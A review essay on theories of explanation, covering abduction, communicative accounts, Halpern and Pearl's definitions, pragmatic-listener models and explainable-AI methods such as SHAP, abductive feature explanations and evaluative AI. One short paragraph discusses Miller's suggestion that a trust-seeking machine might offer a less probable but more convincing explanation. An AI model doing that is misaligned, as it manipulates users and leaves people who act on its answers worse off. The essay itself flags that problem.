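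In a similar case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person who has seen many elephants, all of them grey, infers that all elephants are grey because this would best explain what she has seen. The generalization would not explain why any particular elephant is grey. If only 95 of the 100 balls were red, "nearly all of them are red" would still be a natural explanation for drawing a red ball, and that explanation concerns a probability. Miller's first claim is therefore right about explanations of why a thing has some property, but too strong for explanations of chance results.

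The second claim is easy to support with examples of vague explanations. Hilton describes Justin, who wonders why Laura is cool towards him on dates. She is cool towards everyone she dates, and other women aren't cool towards him, so the cause is very probably something about Laura, but knowing this doesn't help Justin. The explanation "She is shy" is less certain but would give him some idea of what to do.

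Some of Miller's experimental evidence is weaker. Read and Marcus-Newhall told participants about Cheryl, who was tired, nauseous and gaining weight. Participants preferred pregnancy to three separate causes as an explanation. But they weren't told how common these causes were, and Lombrozo objected that they might have thought the single cause more probable. Miller also says that Lombrozo's participants chose the less likely explanation when they had no base rates, but without base rates nothing made that explanation less likely. When participants did have base rates, their choices shifted with the odds.

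In a study by Leddo and colleagues, people rated explanations of why a man went to a restaurant. They rated "he was hungry and had money in his pocket" as more likely than "he was hungry", although two things together can't be more probable than one of them alone. Hilton thinks relevance accounts for results like this. He and Knott found that people rated the money as more informative and relevant once they knew the man was hungry. If Hilton is right, the participants may not have been judging probability at all, even though the researchers asked them to.

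A weaker version of Miller's second claim seems right. An explanation has to be probable enough for the explainer to assert it, and relevance usually decides between explanations that meet this condition. Hilton's lung-cancer experiment, in which a rival cause lowered the ratings, shows that probability matters.

Miller suggests that a machine meant to win people's trust might do better to give a less likely but more convincing explanation. He acknowledges that the machine would then have a different goal from the person who asked. Someone who must act on the answer, such as an engineer deciding which part to redesign, would be worse off with the more convincing explanation.

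### Rival definitions or successive stages?

Hilton and Miller both treat abduction and communication as parts of one activity, and Hilton calls the communication part "tuning" the explanation. *GFGE* (2026), a paper about explainable AI, similarly separates interpreting something for oneself from explaining it to others. This view of explanation fits the Challenger reports well.

However, two people can agree about the stages and still disagree about which one counts as explaining. For Hilton it is mainly the second, whereas the Josephsons' assignment of causal responsibility is complete after the first. This is partly a dispute about a word, but it has practical consequences. For example, if a medical student who is being graded on explaining a case makes the right diagnosis but confuses the patient, the examiner has to decide whether the grade should depend on the diagnosis or on how well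 the student communicated it.

Another difficulty for the stages reading is that people often go through only one stage. Arlene could tell Bob how to make two-sided copies because she had used the machine many times, not because she had inferred a hidden cause. If Holmes infers a cause and tells no one, he goes through only the inference stage.

It is also unclear where the first stage ends. Miller makes selecting a few causes part of the cognitive process, whereas in Hilton's model much of that selection happens during tuning. Each seems right about some cases. An investigator can set aside the oxygen without thinking of a listener, but has to know the question before choosing between the seals and the cold.

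The order isn't fixed either. Leake, whose work on abduction Miller describes, lists deciding what to explain as one of the reasoner's main tasks, and in conversation the explainee's question often determines what that is. When Bob rejected Arlene's first explanation, she had to go back and find another cause. Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo found that trying to explain something can improve people's understanding even when they don't reach the correct explanation.

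The stages reading can accommodate all this if people can skip a stage or return to it, and it then seems better than treating the accounts as rival definitions. It explains why the same doctor can be good at diagnosis and bad at talking to patients, without counting only one of these skills as explaining. It also gives a clearer verdict on the ice story, because the mistake in the diagnosis carries over to the telling and tuning cannot correct it. If the accounts were rivals, a supporter of the social account could call the story a success because the hearer was satisfied. Grice's maxim of quality, however, commits Hilton to judging the story a failure.

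## Can one account be derived from the other?

If diagnosis and telling are stages, the abductive account covers the first and the social account covers the second. A more ambitious idea is that one account is basic and the standards of the other follow from it. Researchers have tried to derive each from the other. People may value simple explanations only because they are easier to tell and follow, which would make the social account basic. Or telling and listening may themselves be forms of abduction, which would make the abductive account basic.

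### Explanation relative to what a person knows

The derivation from communication builds on older theories that define explanation partly by what the explainee knows. Gärdenfors (1980), in *A Pragmatic Approach to Explanations*, argued that judging an explanation requires knowing the "knowledge situation", meaning what someone knows at the time, as well as the explanans and the explanandum. In his theory, the explanans must raise the "belief value" of the explanandum in a non-trivial way. Roughly, it must be information that would have made the fact less surprising to someone who hadn't yet learned of it.

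This lets in too much. Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, object that a falling barometer would then explain the rain, because anyone who saw it fall would expect rain. Their own definition requires a cause. It is relative to an epistemic state, the set of situations that a person considers possible, and has four conditions:

1. The explanandum is true in all these situations, so the person doesn't doubt it.
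2. Wherever the explanans is true in these situations, it causes the explanandum.
3. The explanans contains nothing superfluous.
4. The person considers it possible that the explanans is true and possible that it is false, so it would be news to her.

The same illness can therefore have different explanations for different people. In an example from Gärdenfors, Mr Johansson has lung cancer after years of working with asbestos. Someone who knows about his job but not that asbestos causes lung cancer needs to hear about that link, while someone who already knows about the link needs to hear about his job.

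This definition has an explainee but no explainer, which causes a problem in another of Gärdenfors's examples. Victoria has a tan, and most people would accept a holiday in the Canary Islands as the explanation. The holiday fails the second condition, because she might have gone there, found no sun and used a tanning salon. Only "she went to the Canary Islands and it was sunny" is a complete explanation. Halpern and Pearl call the holiday a partial explanation and measure its goodness by the probability that it caused the tan, given that she took it. If the chance of sunshine was 90 per cent, the goodness is 0.9.

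### What "because" tells a listener

Jacqueline Harding, Tobias Gerstenberg and Thomas Icard add the missing explainer in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*. In their version of the example, Alice comes back from a work trip with a tan. Her friend Bob (not the Bob of the photocopier) asks why, and she says, "I was just in Rome!" Bob knows that the tan must come from the sun in Rome or from something else, such as a tanning salon. That leaves five possible situations:

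| | Was Alice in Rome? | Was Rome sunny? | Did she use a salon? | Was she tanned because she was in Rome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | no |
| 4 | no | yes | yes | no |
| 5 | no | no | yes | no |

(In the second situation, the model counts both the trip and the salon as causes, although either would have been enough.)

The model begins with a "literal" listener, who rules out the situations in which the speaker's statement is false and keeps the relative probabilities of the others. Suppose Bob considers all five situations equally likely, so the probability of sunshine in Rome is 3/5. If he learned only that Alice had been in Rome, he would rule out situations 4 and 5, and the probability would rise to 2/3. But he takes her answer to mean that she is tanned *because* she was in Rome. This also rules out situation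 3, which raises the probability of sunshine to 1. The probability that she used a salon falls from 4/5 to 1/2.

Alice therefore doesn't need to mention the sun. On Halpern and Pearl's measure, her trip would be a partial explanation with a goodness of only 2/3, since it caused the tan in two of the three situations in which she took it. Their second condition requires the explanans to guarantee by itself that it is a cause. In the communication model, Alice gives this guarantee by saying "because" and Bob works out the rest, which seems closer to how people talk.

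### How a true explanation can do harm

A speaker usually has several true answers to choose from. In the model, she estimates how useful each would be to the listener, subtracts the effort it would require of them both, and tends to choose the answer with the highest total. An answer is useful if it leads the listener to better decisions.

Harding and colleagues illustrate this with a thatched house that burns down during a drought. Bob lives nearby, also under thatch, and asks Alice why the house caught fire. He knows about the thatch and the drought but not which of them causes fires, and he considers four possibilities equally likely. He wants to replace his own roof only if thatch is part of the cause. Replacing it always gives him a reward of 0, and keeping it gives him the following:

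| What a fire requires | Reward for keeping the roof |
|---|---|
| Thatch | −1 |
| Drought | +1 |
| Both together | −1 |
| Either one | −1 |

Bob doesn't always choose the better option. If v is the average reward he expects from keeping the roof, he replaces it with probability 1 / (1 + e^(βv)). The "rationality parameter" β is 0 for someone who chooses at random and grows as the person becomes more reliable. With β set to 1, a literal listener behaves like this:

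| What Alice says | Possibilities left | v | Probability that Bob replaces the roof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | all four | −1/2 | 0.62 |
| "Because the roof was thatched" | all but drought alone | −1 | 0.73 |
| "Because there was a drought" | all but thatch alone | −1/3 | 0.58 |

Suppose the fire required both thatch and drought, so Bob should replace his roof. Both of Alice's answers are then true, and they are equally informative, since each rules out one possibility in four. But the answer about the drought makes Bob less likely to replace his roof than if she had said nothing.

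The harm here is small and depends on Bob being unreliable. A literal listener who always chose the option with the higher expected reward would replace the roof in all three cases, because v is always negative.

The harm grows if Bob thinks about why Alice chose her answer. The model's final character, the "pragmatic" listener, weighs each possibility by how likely the speaker would have been to give this answer if that possibility were true. Suppose Bob trusts Alice to choose whichever of the two answers would be more useful to a literal listener. He then reasons that she would have mentioned the thatch if it had mattered at all. When she mentions only the drought, he concludes that thatch is harmless, and the probability that he replaces his roof falls to 0.27. Alice could easily cause this by accident if she didn't know his roof was thatched.

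Harding and colleagues define the goodness of an explanation as the average reward a pragmatic listener gets after hearing it, minus the average reward he gets without it. With the numbers above, the answer about the thatch has a goodness of 0.11 and the answer about the drought has one of −0.35.

### Which virtues follow from usefulness?

Halpern and Pearl's fourth condition requires an explanation to tell the explainee something new. This requirement follows from the communication model, so it doesn't have to be stipulated there. Suppose Alice thinks Bob is equally likely to be deciding whether to replace his roof or whether to move somewhere without droughts. The two causes, the thatch and the drought, are then equally useful to mention. But if Bob already knows that the drought was a cause, mentioning it won't improve his decision about moving, while mentioning the thatch can still improve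 his decision about the roof, so it is better to mention the cause he doesn't know about.

The model also allows exceptions, which the fourth condition rules out. Bob arrives late to meet Charlie, who is cross. Bob knows his lateness is one cause, but he also forgot Charlie's birthday last week and wonders whether that is another. He asks Alice why Charlie is cross, and she says, "Because you were late." Bob already knew this, but he can infer that the birthday isn't a problem, because otherwise Alice would have mentioned it. He can apologise for being late without reminding Charlie of the birthday.

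The preference for short explanations comes from the penalty for speaking. In another example, Bob's milk is gone, and he wants to confront whoever took it. Charlie and Dana both took it, but Bob thinks it equally likely that Charlie alone, Dana alone or both did. With the paper's rewards, Bob earns 1 if Alice names both culprits. If she names only one, he earns 0.5 on average, assuming he tosses a coin between options that look equally good. Alice should therefore name the second culprit only if the penalty for doing so is less than 0.5.

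This explains why a speaker might *mention* fewer causes, but not why a hypothesis that *assumes* fewer should be more probable. In the alien case, the single disease was more probable when all the diseases were equally rare. Harding and colleagues acknowledge that they use "simplicity" in a different sense from philosophers who mean that a theory assumes little. Their model can give the hypothesis with fewer causes a higher prior probability for the listener, but it doesn't derive that prior from anything about communication. The effort of speaking might still help to explain why people find one cause more *satisfying* than two, even when they know the probabilities.

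The model does better with the choice between a rare cause and a common one. Alice often won't know what Bob has to decide, so she assumes he wants to know how to prevent or bring about similar events. Suppose one house in five is thatched and four summers in five are dry.

- If a fire requires both thatch and drought, changing the roof makes a difference in every dry summer, or 80 per cent of the time. Changing the weather makes a difference only to thatched houses, which are 20 per cent of the total. Alice should mention the thatch, the rarer cause.
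- If either is enough, changing the roof makes a difference only in wet summers (20 per cent), and changing the weather only to houses without thatch (80 per cent). Alice should mention the drought, the more common cause.

People choose causes in roughly this way in experiments, although for decades researchers thought that they always preferred the unusual cause.

### What the speaker must already know

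The philosopher Michael Strevens took the opposite view of communication in 2008. He thought that understanding the nature of explanation means looking past the habits of communication to the explanatory facts themselves. A philosopher might occasionally discuss those habits, as an astronomer might study how the atmosphere distorts light to see the stars better.

Harding and colleagues reply, in effect, that the distortion includes much of what philosophers have tried to explain. People have firm views about which true explanations are better, and no explanation can list every cause. They return to Hanson's example of a fatal accident, which a planner traced to the shrubbery and a carriage-builder to the brakes. In Hanson's full version, a physician also traces the death to bleeding. Harding and colleagues think the speakers' professions seem to determine their answers because each profession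 suggests an audience. If the physician had seen the crash and a court asked her whether the driver was distracted, talking about bleeding would be unhelpful.

This is a good argument that audiences affect which explanation is best. But Strevens could accept the model and keep his view. The model takes the causes as given, and works with nearly any theory of what makes one event a cause of another. Communication determines only which of these causes a speaker should mention. So if the explanatory facts are the causal facts, they are among the model's assumptions.

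A related problem is that Alice knows everything in the worked examples, including whether the fire required thatch, drought or both, and who took the milk. Harding and colleagues say that future work could drop this assumption. Suppose Alice is sure that the fire required either both factors or drought alone, but doesn't know which. With a literal listener and the numbers above, it is better to mention the thatch if she thinks the probability that both were required is above 50 per cent, and the drought if she thinks it is below. The model can turn this probability into a choice of words, but Alice has to obtain the probability by comparing the two hypotheses with the evidence, which is what the abductive account describes.

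*Unifying inference and selection in singular causal explanation* (2025) reports an experiment with 284 people that examined the two tasks together. Participants used the available evidence to infer causes they hadn't observed, and they showed familiar patterns in which causes they cited. But their preferences differed from predictions in important ways, so we can't safely assume that people first finish the diagnosis and then choose which causes to cite exactly as if they had known them all along.

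Truth is another standard that the derivation doesn't fully produce. The formula for the speaker's choice has terms for usefulness and cost but none for truth. If the fire required both factors, a literal listener who heard the false statement "thatch alone caused it" would replace his roof exactly as often as one who heard the truth. The false statement would therefore be as useful for his decision as the correct diagnosis. Harding and colleagues could add a rule against false statements, but they would then be assuming this standard instead of deriving it.

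Harding and colleagues do have a proposal about people who look for explanations alone. A scientist who wants to explain a result is trying to become able to answer a hypothetical listener, with goals similar to her own, who asks why it happened. She needn't want to tell anyone. This plausibly describes her aim, and it covers Arlene's minutes alone with the photocopier. It doesn't give Arlene a way to decide between a changed setting and a broken part. It also doesn't help her think of a cause that hasn't occurred to her, because the listener in the model already knows all the possible factors. If Leverrier's readers had been like that listener, they could not have learned from his explanation to consider an unseen planet. Harding and colleagues admit that explanations are often most useful when they introduce something new in this way.

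### Listening as a form of abduction

We can start with the listener to derive the social account from the abductive one. In 1993 Jerry Hobbs and colleagues proposed that interpreting what someone says is abduction, in which the listener looks for the best explanation of why the speaker's words would be true. When Bob hears that Alice got her tan on a trip to Rome, for example, sunshine is part of the best explanation of how the trip could have given her a tan.

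The pragmatic listener multiplies the prior probability of each situation by the probability that the speaker would have given this answer in that situation. The doctor on Zorg used the same rule to compare her diagnoses, with symptoms in place of the speaker's answer. The communication model therefore contains an abductive inference, and it couldn't account for the exchange about Charlie's birthday without one.

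Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg (2022), in *Inference From Explanation*, tested whether people reason this way. In one version of their first experiment, participants watched two balls roll towards a third. Each ball had to get past a blocker. One blocker let balls through 80 per cent of the time, and the other 20 per cent. Both balls got through, and the third ball went through a gate. Some participants learned that this required both balls, and others that either ball was enough. In the other version, two employees entered an office and set off a motion detector, although their boss had told one of them to stay away.

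The 154 participants first chose an explanation themselves. When the outcome required both events, 89 per cent cited the unlikely or forbidden one. When either event was enough, 32 per cent did. Next they saw a similar scene that didn't show which event was the unusual one, and learned which event a fictional participant had cited. They rated how likely it was, from 0 to 100, that the cited event was the unusual one. The average was 85 when the outcome required both events and 41 when either was enough. Since 41 is close to the midpoint, participants drew a strong conclusion only when both events were required.

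In the second experiment, 143 participants knew which event was unusual but not whether the outcome had required both events. Their average rating in favour of "both required" was 74 out of 100 when Ben cited the unusual event and 27 when he cited the normal one.

Bayes' rule predicts the first of these ratings well. In their own explanations, 87 per cent of these participants had cited the unusual event when both events were required, and 33 per cent had done so when either was enough. If the two arrangements are equally likely beforehand, the probability that both events were required should be 0.87 / (0.87 + 0.33), or about 73 per cent, after Ben cites the unusual event. It should be 0.13 / (0.13 + 0.67), or about 16 per cent, after he cites the normal event, so participants were more cautious than the rule in that case. Each experiment excluded between a quarter and a third of the people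 recruited, mostly for misunderstanding the set-up, so the results describe attentive listeners.

Participants seem to have considered what they would have said in Ben's place. In the second experiment, 80 participants had switched from citing the unusual event to citing the normal one when either was enough. Their ratings differed by 59 points depending on which event Ben cited, compared with 31 points among the 44 who had cited the unusual event both times.

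Listeners can also use a speaker's choice of cause to discover a general rule. In *Functional rule inference from causal selection explanations* (2024), participants saw random draws from urns and tried to work out the rule that determined the outcomes. Those who also learned which draws other people would pick as causes came significantly closer to the rule than those who only saw the draws or than those who received other information about which draws were causally relevant.

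These experiments are good evidence that listeners infer more than a speaker tells them, but weaker evidence that speakers choose causes for a listener's benefit. Ben was only choosing the better of two descriptions. Kirfel and colleagues note that listeners need only assume that a speaker is using "because" in the ordinary way, so the speaker doesn't have to be thinking about the listener.

### Can abduction tell a speaker what to say?

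A full derivation from inference would have to cover the speaker as well. In *Towards the Role of Theory of Mind in Explanation*, Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith (2020) begin with a standard logical definition of abduction, in which a hypothesis explains a fact if, together with a set of background beliefs, it implies the fact without contradiction. They then replace the background beliefs with the explainee's beliefs and allow the explainee to give up beliefs that conflict with the explanation.

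In their example, Mary's roof has a hole, and rain during the night has made the floor wet. One of her housemates knows about the hole but slept in a windowless room, so she tells him that it rained. Tom noticed the rain but has just come back from a trip, so she tells him about the hole. If she mixes the two men up and tells the first about the hole, she hasn't explained anything, because he still doesn't know about the rain. The definition gives the right result in all these cases.

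It gets this result by assuming that Mary should start from her housemate's beliefs. Abduction doesn't give her a reason to do this, just as it didn't give the doctor a reason to mention only the Humel infection to her colleague. Mary's reason is that she wants her housemate to understand, which is the social account's starting point.

The definition also loses the earlier distinctions between explaining and arguing and between causes and evidence. It requires the explainee to believe the explanandum afterwards but not beforehand, and in the formal version of the example Mary thinks that both housemates believe the floor is dry. She is therefore partly arguing, in Walton's sense, that the floor is wet, and not only explaining why. The definition doesn't mention causes. If Mary said that Tom had just slipped on a puddle indoors, her housemate would conclude that the floor was wet but wouldn't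 know why, as with the falling barometer. A version that required a cause would exclude the puddle example, as Halpern and Pearl's definition does, and their first condition would also exclude Mary's argument that the floor is wet. The explainee's beliefs would still have to come from outside the theory of inference.

### When explaining helps without the right answer

Another link between the accounts is the effect that explaining has on the explainer. Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2015), in *Inference to the Best Explanation (IBE) Versus Explaining for the Best Inference*, point out that most theories value explaining only because it can lead to a true explanation. On those theories, reading the answer in a reliable book would be just as good. They suggest that explaining can improve people's inferences even when the resulting explanation is false, and call this "explaining for the best inference".

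Their main evidence is a 2014 study of young children by Caren Walker and colleagues. Each child saw three blocks. The first made a toy work, the second looked like the first but didn't make the toy work, and the third looked different but did. An experimenter then revealed a part hidden inside the first block and asked which other block was likely to have the same part. Younger children tend to choose the block that looks similar, while older children and adults tend to choose the one that has the same effect. Children were significantly more likely to choose the block with the same effect if the experimenter had asked them to explain why each block did or didn't make the toy work, even though nobody told them whether their explanations were right.

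Explaining also helped children who didn't explain the effect by what was inside the block. Children who mostly appealed to the block's appearance chose the block with the same effect 53 per cent of the time, and those who appealed to what kind of block it was did so 63 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for children who didn't have to explain anything. If explaining helped only by leading children to the right explanation, those who appealed to appearance shouldn't have done better than those who didn't explain.

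These comparisons are weak evidence. The highest figure, 88 per cent, came from four children, two who gave a different type of explanation each time and two who mostly had no guess. Children who gave miscellaneous explanations scored 45 per cent, hardly more than those who gave none. The groups also depended on how the children answered, so they may have differed in other ways. The overall effect of asking for explanations is much better supported than the claim that every kind of false explanation helps.

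Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo suggest several ways explaining could help people learn. It may direct attention to features that matter causally. In one study, children who explained how a set of gears worked were better at choosing a working replacement for a missing gear, but worse at remembering the missing gear's colour. Explaining may also lead people to compare cases, describe them more abstractly, or notice that they understand less than they thought. But it can also impair learning, because people sometimes hold on to a false explanation.

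Brockbank and Walker (2022) later placed the benefit of explaining at an earlier stage than selection. In *Explanation impacts hypothesis generation, but not evaluation, during learning*, they report that explaining affected which hypotheses learners came up with, but not how they evaluated them. If this holds more widely, it matters for van Fraassen's objection that people may only be choosing the best of a bad lot, because explaining could improve the lot even if it doesn't make people better at choosing from it.

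This gives a reason to expect telling and inferring to help each other. When Arlene tries to explain the fault to Bob, she may think of a cause she missed when alone with the machine. But even if explaining it to him improves her reasoning, that doesn't make communication the basis of good reasoning. People also benefit from explaining things to themselves, and Arlene still needs some way to tell whether her new idea is true. Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo don't claim to provide one. Looking for similar causes behind similar effects helped the children because the blocks worked that way, and Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo accept that their proposal doesn't solve the old problem of justifying such assumptions about the world.

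## When a machine's output is explained, who does the inferring?

The children in Walker's experiment had to explain why a block made a toy work before anyone had shown them what was inside the block. People who use a machine-learning model, a program that learns its rules from examples, face a similar task. They know the input and the output, but not why one led to the other. Researchers in explainable AI have built tools to help, and these tools differ in how much of the inference they leave to the user.

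### Scores for each feature

Feature attribution scores each input feature by how much it contributed to the output. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, trained a simple model to estimate whether people in Germany earned more than the median income. The model used 20 characteristics, such as age, height and whether the person had a degree. A method called SHAP then gave each characteristic a score, positive if it raised the estimate and negative if it lowered it.

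SHAP scores each feature by the amount it adds to the model's estimate, averaged over the different orders in which the features could be added. Suppose the estimate for a woman is 50 per cent with no information about her, 60 per cent with only her degree, 70 per cent with only her full-time job, and 90 per cent with both. The degree adds 10 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its score is 15. The job adds 20 if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its score is 25. The two scores add up to 40 points, the whole difference between 50 and 90.

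The scores therefore answer a why-question with a fixed foil: why 90 per cent rather than the estimate for an unknown person? By Lewis's definition this is already an explanation, because it gives some information about causes. But it also leaves the user with a new explanandum, the score itself. If height gets a high score for a tall man, the model may be responding to a real link between height and pay or to an accident of the people in its training data, and the score would be the same in both cases. To find out which, the user has to think of these hypotheses herself and find a test, such as checking whether taller people earn more in other data.

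*Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Sokol and Flach, 2021) builds this division of labour into its definition of explainability as reasoning applied to insights into a model, in the light of the explainee's background knowledge. Sokol and Flach cite David Marr's remark that nobody can understand how birds fly by studying only feathers, because the shape of a feather makes sense only to someone who understands aerodynamics. Attribution scores also make sense only to someone with the relevant background knowledge, and many people find them hard to read. Kornowicz added written descriptions after a pretest in which people didn't understand the bar charts well, and he cites a 2020 study in which even data scientists struggled with similar tools.

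### Features that guarantee the output

Alexey Ignatiev, Joao Marques-Silva and colleagues wanted explanations that come with a proof. The "abductive explanations" of *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018) have since become a research field of their own. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, give a definition that applies to any classifier. Let x be the actual input, f the model and Ω the set of inputs under consideration. A set of features S explains the output if:

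for every x′ in Ω, if x′ has the same values as x for all the features in S, then f(x′) = f(x).

The full set of features always passes this test, so researchers look for a *minimal* set, one that loses the guarantee if any feature is removed.

Miller's survey includes a table for classifying arthropods that is small enough to work through by hand. The last column, which is not Miller's, follows from the definition if the four rows are the only possible inputs.

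| Type | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings | Minimal explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | no | 8 | no | 0 | 8 legs; *or* 8 eyes; *or* no compound eyes; *or* no wings |
| Beetle | 6 | no | 2 | yes | 2 | 2 eyes |
| Bee | 6 | yes | 5 | yes | 4 | a stinger; *or* 4 wings |
| Fly | 6 | no | 5 | yes | 2 | 5 eyes and 2 wings; *or* 5 eyes and no stinger |

To explain "Fly", a program can start with all five features fixed and release them one at a time:

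1. It releases the legs, then the stinger, then the compound eyes. Five eyes and two wings still fit only the fly, so none of these three is needed.
2. It releases the wings. Five eyes alone would also fit a bee, so it puts the wings back.
3. It releases the eyes. Two wings alone would also fit a beetle, so it puts the eyes back.

The program ends with five eyes and two wings. If it had tried the wings before the stinger, it would have ended with five eyes and no stinger. The order of the checks therefore determines which explanation the user gets, although the order has nothing to do with what she wants to know.

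Her question sometimes determines which explanation to give. If she asks "Why Fly rather than Beetle?", the number of eyes is a complete answer, because it is the only difference between flies and beetles in the table. But if she asks "Why Fly rather than Bee?", the stinger and the wings are equally good answers, and the eyes are irrelevant.

A foil doesn't always narrow the possible explanations to one. In an imaginary dialogue that accompanies Miller's table, a user asks why an image shows a spider rather than a beetle, and the program cites the spider's eight legs. Spiders and beetles also differ in their wings and in the number and type of their eyes, so there is no logical reason to prefer the legs. The best reason to choose them is that anyone can count legs in a photograph, and the program in the dialogue goes on to highlight them. To choose well, the program has to consider what the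 explainee can see and already knows, as we would expect from the social account.

The guarantee also depends on which inputs are possible. Suppose someone adds a scorpion to the table, with a stinger but otherwise the same values as the spider. Eight legs no longer guarantee "Spider". Every minimal explanation must now include the absence of a stinger, which none included before, plus one of the four earlier features.

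### Is this abduction?

Peirce's schema ends with a reason to *suspect* that a hypothesis is true. In the arthropod example, the program instead uses deduction to prove, from the model and the fly's features, that some of those features are enough for the output.

The name comes from the logical definition of abduction that Shvo and colleagues began with, in which a hypothesis and background beliefs together imply the fact. Here the model replaces the background beliefs, and "five eyes and two wings" replaces the hypothesis. When a doctor chooses between hepatitis and a tumour, either hypothesis may be false, but both explanations of "Fly" are true, so neither is more probable than the other. For the same reason, a smaller set of features doesn't assume fewer uncertain causes, so it isn't simpler in Lombrozo's sense.

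The user can still learn from the proof that the model's output depended on the insect having five eyes, though she could already see the eyes themselves. Before the proof, she was like someone who knows that Mr Johansson worked with asbestos but not that asbestos causes cancer.

Another advantage of this certainty is that van Fraassen's worry about choosing the best of a bad lot doesn't arise, because the program can check every set of features. The worry returns when someone asks why the model relies on those features. Miller's imaginary user asks how the program knows that spiders have eight legs, and is told that almost all the eight-legged animals in its training data were labelled as spiders. With a real model, the answer to such a question is usually a hypothesis.

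### How far the proofs reach

Nobody can check a neural network's possible inputs by eye, so each check becomes a "verification query", a search for any permitted input that would change the output. According to *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025), one query can show that a set of features is sufficient to guarantee the output, but finding a minimal set takes many. Removing features from the set one by one takes roughly one query per feature, and even the small photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard test collection, have 1,024 pixels each.

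A program can't save time by testing each feature separately and then releasing all those that passed. In the fly example, either the wings or the stinger can be released while the other stays fixed, but if both are released, the insect could be a bee.

Boumazouza and colleagues get round this with approximate bounds. For each rival class i, they calculate an upper limit b_i on how far its score exceeds the winning class's score at the actual input. This is negative if the winner is safely ahead. They also calculate c_ij, the most that releasing feature j could add to the rival's side. The program can release a whole group of features A at once if, for every rival i:

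b_i + (the sum of c_ij over all features j in A) ≤ 0

Suppose the winning class leads its only rival by 5 points, and changing three pixels could reduce that lead by at most 1, 1.5 and 2 points respectively. All three can be dropped from the explanation, because the total is 4.5. A fourth pixel that could reduce the lead by 1 point has to stay for now, since the total would be 5.5. The network's prediction might stay the same even if all four pixels changed, because the worst cases may never occur together. The method is therefore safe, but it can leave more features in the explanation than necessary.

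Using this method, Boumazouza and colleagues produced smaller explanations in less time than VERIX+, the best earlier tool, and the first explanations of this kind for a ResNet, a common type of image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, where exact methods are impractical. This is progress, but the network is far smaller than today's language models. The guarantee also covers only small changes to one picture, so the user still doesn't know how the network would treat a different photograph of the same animal.

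### Should the machine do the abduction, or help the user do it?

Kyrylo Medianovskyi and Ahti-Veikko Pietarinen argued in *On Explainable AI and Abductive Inference* (2022) that methods for explaining machine-learning models produce sets of causal attributions and leave the person receiving the explanation to decide which to accept. They blamed this on machine learning's reliance on induction, or generalising from examples. They thought a machine could make that decision only if its algorithms performed genuine abduction.

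Their description fits the tall man's score well, but the remedy is less certain. A machine that could find the best hypothesis about why a model relies on height would still need information about what the user was asking, as the ties in the arthropod table show. Kornowicz cites a 2024 paper in which Gouveia and Malík make a similar complaint about most AI systems but suggest that language models could help. Language models can produce hypotheses, even about their own outputs, but a plausible hypothesis may still be false.

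Peirce wondered in 1887 how much thinking a machine could do, and how much "must be left for the living mind". Hoffman, Clancey and Mueller (2020), in *Explaining AI as an Exploratory Process*, would leave abduction to the user and build machines to support it. They find five steps of abduction in Peirce's writings: a person notices something surprising, thinks of possible explanations, judges how plausible they are, settles on one, and keeps testing it against new cases. Because this takes time and effort, they expect little from systems that "spoon feed" users finished explanations.

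They add that most explanations in the field concern a single output and don't help anyone find where a program works badly. They recommend tools for exploring a program's limits and ways for users to share their discoveries. For instance, an entomologist might give the arthropod classifier pictures of beetles with folded wings and warn colleagues if it misclassifies them.

Hoffman and colleagues go further and deny that being an explanation is a property of statements. That seems too strong, because Arlene's sentence about the default setting can explain the one-sided copies to someone who did no exploring. Their practical advice doesn't depend on this claim. They had no experiment of their own to support the advice, but they describe a 2003 training program by Kees van Dongen and colleagues that encouraged trainees to list several hypotheses and the evidence for and against each.

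### Evidence instead of a recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes a similar idea for decision support. He points out that a doctor using a diagnostic program has two things to explain, the patient's symptoms and the program's output. Explainable AI has mostly helped with the output, but the doctor has to decide what caused the symptoms.

Miller asks readers to imagine two friends with good judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and then explains why. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you evidence for and against it, but never an answer. When he asked an audience of more than 100 people which they preferred, only three chose Bluster, though people at a talk are a poor guide to what busy doctors would choose. He argues that existing tools resemble Bluster, and that users tend either to ignore their advice or to follow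 it even when it is wrong.

He calls his alternative "evaluative AI". In his example, a program for diagnosing skin lesions highlights three of seven possible conditions as likely. The doctor selects one, basal cell carcinoma, and sees that the lesion's colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support it, while its asymmetric shape and itchiness count against it. She can then look at the others the same way before deciding.

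Miller expects better decisions because of research on how experts think. In Jenny Rudolph's 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists, those who fixated on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The best decisions came from those who quickly formed a hypothesis and then looked for evidence against it.

The doctor doesn't do all the inferring even here. The program has already ruled out four conditions, so she could still end up with the best of a bad lot. Miller himself warns that people who ignore recommendations may ignore evidence as well, and that weighing it will probably take more effort. He therefore recommends the approach for important decisions that people make rarely and have time to think about.

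### What happened when people tried it

Three experiments have tested the proposal directly. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) ran the first controlled comparison in *Towards the New XAI*, Kornowicz ran the second later that year, and Benk and Miller (2026) reported the third in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*. The first two measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and always answering 50 per cent gives a score of 0.25.

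| | Le and colleagues | Kornowicz | Benk and Miller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 302 | 375 | 290 |
| Task | Is this house's price low, medium or high? | Does this person earn more than the median? | Do these 16 words contain a given theme? |
| Accuracy with a recommendation | 0.290 (with evidence for it) | 0.173 alone, 0.201 with evidence | No significant difference between groups |
| Accuracy with evidence only, on each option | 0.267 | 0.230 | No significant difference between groups |
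| Time | About 18 minutes for 12 houses in both groups | 52 seconds per person, against 41 with a recommendation alone | 48.5 seconds per decision, against 28.9 with a recommendation alone |

Le and colleagues calculated the evidence from each feature of a house with a formula called the weight of evidence:

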